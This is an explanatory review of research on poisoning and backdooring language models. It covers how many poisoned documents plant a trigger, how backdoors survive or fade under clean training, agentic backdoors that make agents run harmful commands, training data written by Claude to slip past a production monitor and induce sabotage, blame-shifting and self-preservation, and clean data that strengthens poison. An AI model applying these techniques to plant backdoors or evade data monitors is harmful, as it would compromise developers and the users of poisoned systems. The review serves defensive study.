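Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this reasoning by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three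 random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals can be measured only once the model has been trained to refuse.

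They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size.

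A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoning rate of

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

At a rate of 0.1%, the same attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
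| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The training data grew about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, so the attacker does not need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues tried only three document counts, so their results don't quite show that the number needed is constant. The minimum could have been just over 100 documents for the smallest model and close to 250 for the largest.

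The training curves suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor is closer to constant across model sizes. At any given point in training, models of all sizes had processed the same share of their data and therefore the same number of poisoned documents. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in each. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for the different models overlapped throughout training.

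The two smaller models were about equally easy to poison with half or double the usual data, so extra clean text can't have diluted the poison much. This fits the earlier results on image backdoors, including Carlini and Terzis's, since clean data almost never contains the trigger. Larger models may need no more poison because they learn more from each example, but there would be little dilution for this to offset.

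### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Making a model produce random text is a crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German and otherwise write normally. To save computation, they started from a checkpoint halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. They varied how often a training batch contained poison and how much poison each poisoned batch contained. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When poison filled a large part of a batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

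In another test, they trained three Pythia checkpoints, from early, middle and late in pretraining, on entirely poisoned batches of 1,024 examples. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, or about 4,000 examples, however much clean text they had seen before. This is far more than 250, so the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only within one attack, and changes with the behaviour and with how the poison is spread.

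The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which is a production system, although they were poisoning their own copy of the model. For the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

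They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. Both are below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, possibly because of rounding in the printed formula. The ratio between the two estimates is more useful than either number. With a hundred times as much data, an attack needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples. The size of the training steps mattered far more. Cutting the service's step-size setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

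Later work on fine-tuning is mostly consistent with this. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety classifier, regardless of the size of its training set.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about a different fine-tuning attack, reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In its example, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. That comparison alone can't show which one matters, because adding more than 2,000 poisoned examples may not have made the attack any stronger. A test would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and change only the amount of clean data.

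### Clean training after the poison

None of the 72 models was fine-tuned, although every commercial chatbot is. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of later training only in their smaller experiments. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly became less successful. The speed of the decline depended on how they had spread the poison, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. In a run from near the end of pretraining, success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Meanwhile, the model stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

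Fine-tuning aimed at the planted behaviour was much more effective. The researchers used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar recovery in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The attack altered some of the 4,500 examples of refusals used in instruction tuning. Poisoning 2% of them, or 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90%. But in tests with 0.5% poison, clean preference training disabled the backdoor.

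Other experiments had the opposite result. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family in 2024 and found that they persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. However, those backdoors did not come from pretraining.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported the first test of the whole sequence for a model that takes actions, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This took three stages of clean training: instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful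 command.

| Success after all clean training | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More effective trigger | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Less effective trigger | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The clean training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-weight model and the more effective trigger, the attack's success rate was low right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Without the trigger, the agents ran the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

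These percentages favor the attacker because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. A score of 92.7% could come from an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, which is reasonable for an action that needs to work only once.

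These results probably differ because of what the later training covered. Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training taught the reverse of the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' clean training taught the agent to use a computer and to answer safely, but none of it seems to have contradicted the association the poison had created. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests mostly disappeared while the one for gibberish survived. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests but rarely train them not to produce random tokens after a particular phrase.

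### Would 250 documents poison a much larger model?

Commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights and train on far more text. If the minimum number of poisoned documents grew as fast as the results from the 72 models allow, from just over 100 at 12 billion tokens to 250 at 260 billion, it would grow roughly as the 0.3 power of dataset size. Poisoning a dataset 100 times larger, with 26 trillion tokens, would then take about 1,000 documents, while a fixed rate of 0.1% would take over 15 million. Percentages would therefore be misleading even if the count isn't exactly constant, as long as the trend continues over another factor of 100.

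Extending the result to other behaviours is less safe, because producing random text requires little of a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 72 models learned only to produce gibberish, which does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

Hu and colleagues' results support this. They lowered the poisoning rate for their largest model, using the less effective trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, the attack's final success rate was 20.0%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with zero when they removed the trigger. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as in the earlier study but contained a similar number of tokens (500,000 compared with 420,000). Each low-rate result comes from a single model,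 and the more effective trigger might have done better, but a small fixed number of poisoned documents evidently did not guarantee a useful attack on an agent. The wording of the documents also mattered, with two ways of writing them leading to success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% at the same 0.1% poisoning rate.

The effect of size in this study is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest about 170 tokens per weight and the largest 25. The attack's success rose steeply with size when the amounts of clean and poisoned text stayed the same, in line with what Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take more computation than they had. They also don't know how well poisoning would work in the extra stage of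 training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining.

Both groups put the poison straight into the training data, but a real attacker would first have to get it through the developer's collection and filtering. If a filter removed 99% of the poisoned documents, 25,000 would have to reach it for 250 to remain. If the developer also used only one in ten of the pages it collected, the attacker would have to publish 250,000. Filters for text quality would probably catch many documents that end in hundreds of random tokens. Ordinary-looking prose is harder to remove, and Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues showing that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for web text.

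An outside attacker also can't normally know which pages a developer collected, whether it removed near-copies, or how it will fine-tune the model, although expired domains and the predictable timing of Wikipedia's snapshots give the attacker some control over what enters a dataset. The attacker learns whether the poison worked only when the finished model becomes available, often many months later. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack from poisoned document to deployed model.

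### Poison and performance on clean text

The poisoning rate still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models, one on partly corrupted text and one on clean text, and compared their perplexity on ordinary clean text. For a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the relative increase was approximately

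$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This was surprising because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. Suppose a model learns the mean of its data, the clean examples average 0 and every poisoned example is 10. At poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the learned mean is $10\varepsilon$. The squared error relative to the clean mean is $100\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poisoning rate cuts the error to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that the same quadratic relationship holds generally for smooth losses. The loss is flat near the best weights, so shifting the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$ raises the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

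To explain other exponents, they constructed a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its clean data has a heavy tail, which means that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner caps the influence of extreme values. A high cap keeps more of the rare clean information but lets the poison pull harder, and the best compromise moves with the poisoning rate. If the chance of a value above $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, the exponent is

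$$a = \frac{q}{q+2} \quad \text{or} \quad a = 2 - \frac{2}{q}$$

The left-hand formula applies when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the right-hand one applies when examples far outnumber weights. With $q = 3$, the formulas give 0.6 and 1.33. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then reduce the damage about 4-fold or 21-fold, compared with 100-fold under the simple argument. By this account, small amounts of bad text do more harm than tests with large amounts would suggest.

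Simulations of the solvable model confirmed both exponents. For real language models, Halder and colleagues only hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect as the cap. Their scaling plots measure loss of quality on clean text, not the success of a backdoor, and a backdoor can work perfectly while $\Delta$ stays too small to notice. They also used higher poisoning rates than attack studies do. The theory therefore neither supports nor contradicts the near-constant count.

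### Training data that passes a screen

Developers can screen fine-tuning data much more closely than a web crawl because there is less of it. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a test of how well such screening works. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model write training data meant to make a small research model misaligned, for example so that it would undermine human oversight. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it.

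Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset had up to 5,000 examples. The researchers rejected a dataset if the monitor flagged more than 10% of its examples or more than 100 in total, so the limit for a full-size dataset was 2%. They trained the research model on each dataset that passed and tested whether the model would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or put faults in a program. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel and shared a log of earlier attempts.

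Over several runs, Claude produced thousands of datasets. Some caused broader misalignment than the datasets already known from research, and very few of their examples were flagged. No single example looked objectionable, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that Anthropic reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

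Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would not have the monitor to practise on. The datasets also did not have to resemble real training data, and the model was fine-tuned on them alone, whereas poison would normally be a small part of a larger set. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models and describes the monitor as one of several defences. The experiment still establishes a weakness in judging examples one at a time, which is also how many filters for web data work.

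### When clean data strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that a developer who checks a suspect batch of data by fine-tuning a test model on it can miss a backdoor that appears when a model is trained on the same batch mixed with clean data.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These 5,000 examples contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can pass such traits to another copy of itself through unrelated data. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these examples alone, it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time if the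 question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the result. The same 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect when the model trained on them alone for as many steps as it did on the largest mixture. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all were poisoned.

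Clarke and colleagues explain this by what the model can infer from the data. In the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can attribute the German trait to either. It attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't involve that task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not the cause, which leaves the name. In their simplified regression model, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name is

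$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how difficult it is for the model to learn to attribute the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 5,000 matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.06 even with 100,000 clean ones. The experiments showed a similar minimum of about 500 poisoned examples for Qwen3-8B.

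Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small network for handwritten digits, so it does not depend on hidden signals between copies of a model. They fine-tuned the network on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other classes. The network classified only 9.8% of patched digits from those other classes as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, unpatched digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

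In a third setting, the poison was examples of a model cheating on a graded task after an instruction that asks only for a passing grade. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, slightly more than the 4.3% before this training. When clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one. The rate was lower when the clean data was less similar to the poison, at 9.7% with general instruction data and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

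Souly and colleagues had found that clean data made little difference, but here it was necessary. The two results may be compatible. A pretraining corpus always contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger, so the contrast is there from the start and adding more clean text changes little. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, though, and their language models had only 4 and 8 billion weights. The smaller one, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples. The optimiser also mattered, since Gemma never answered in German when the researchers replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent.

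Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers who combine data from several sources first remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as its templates. They have not yet tested this precaution.
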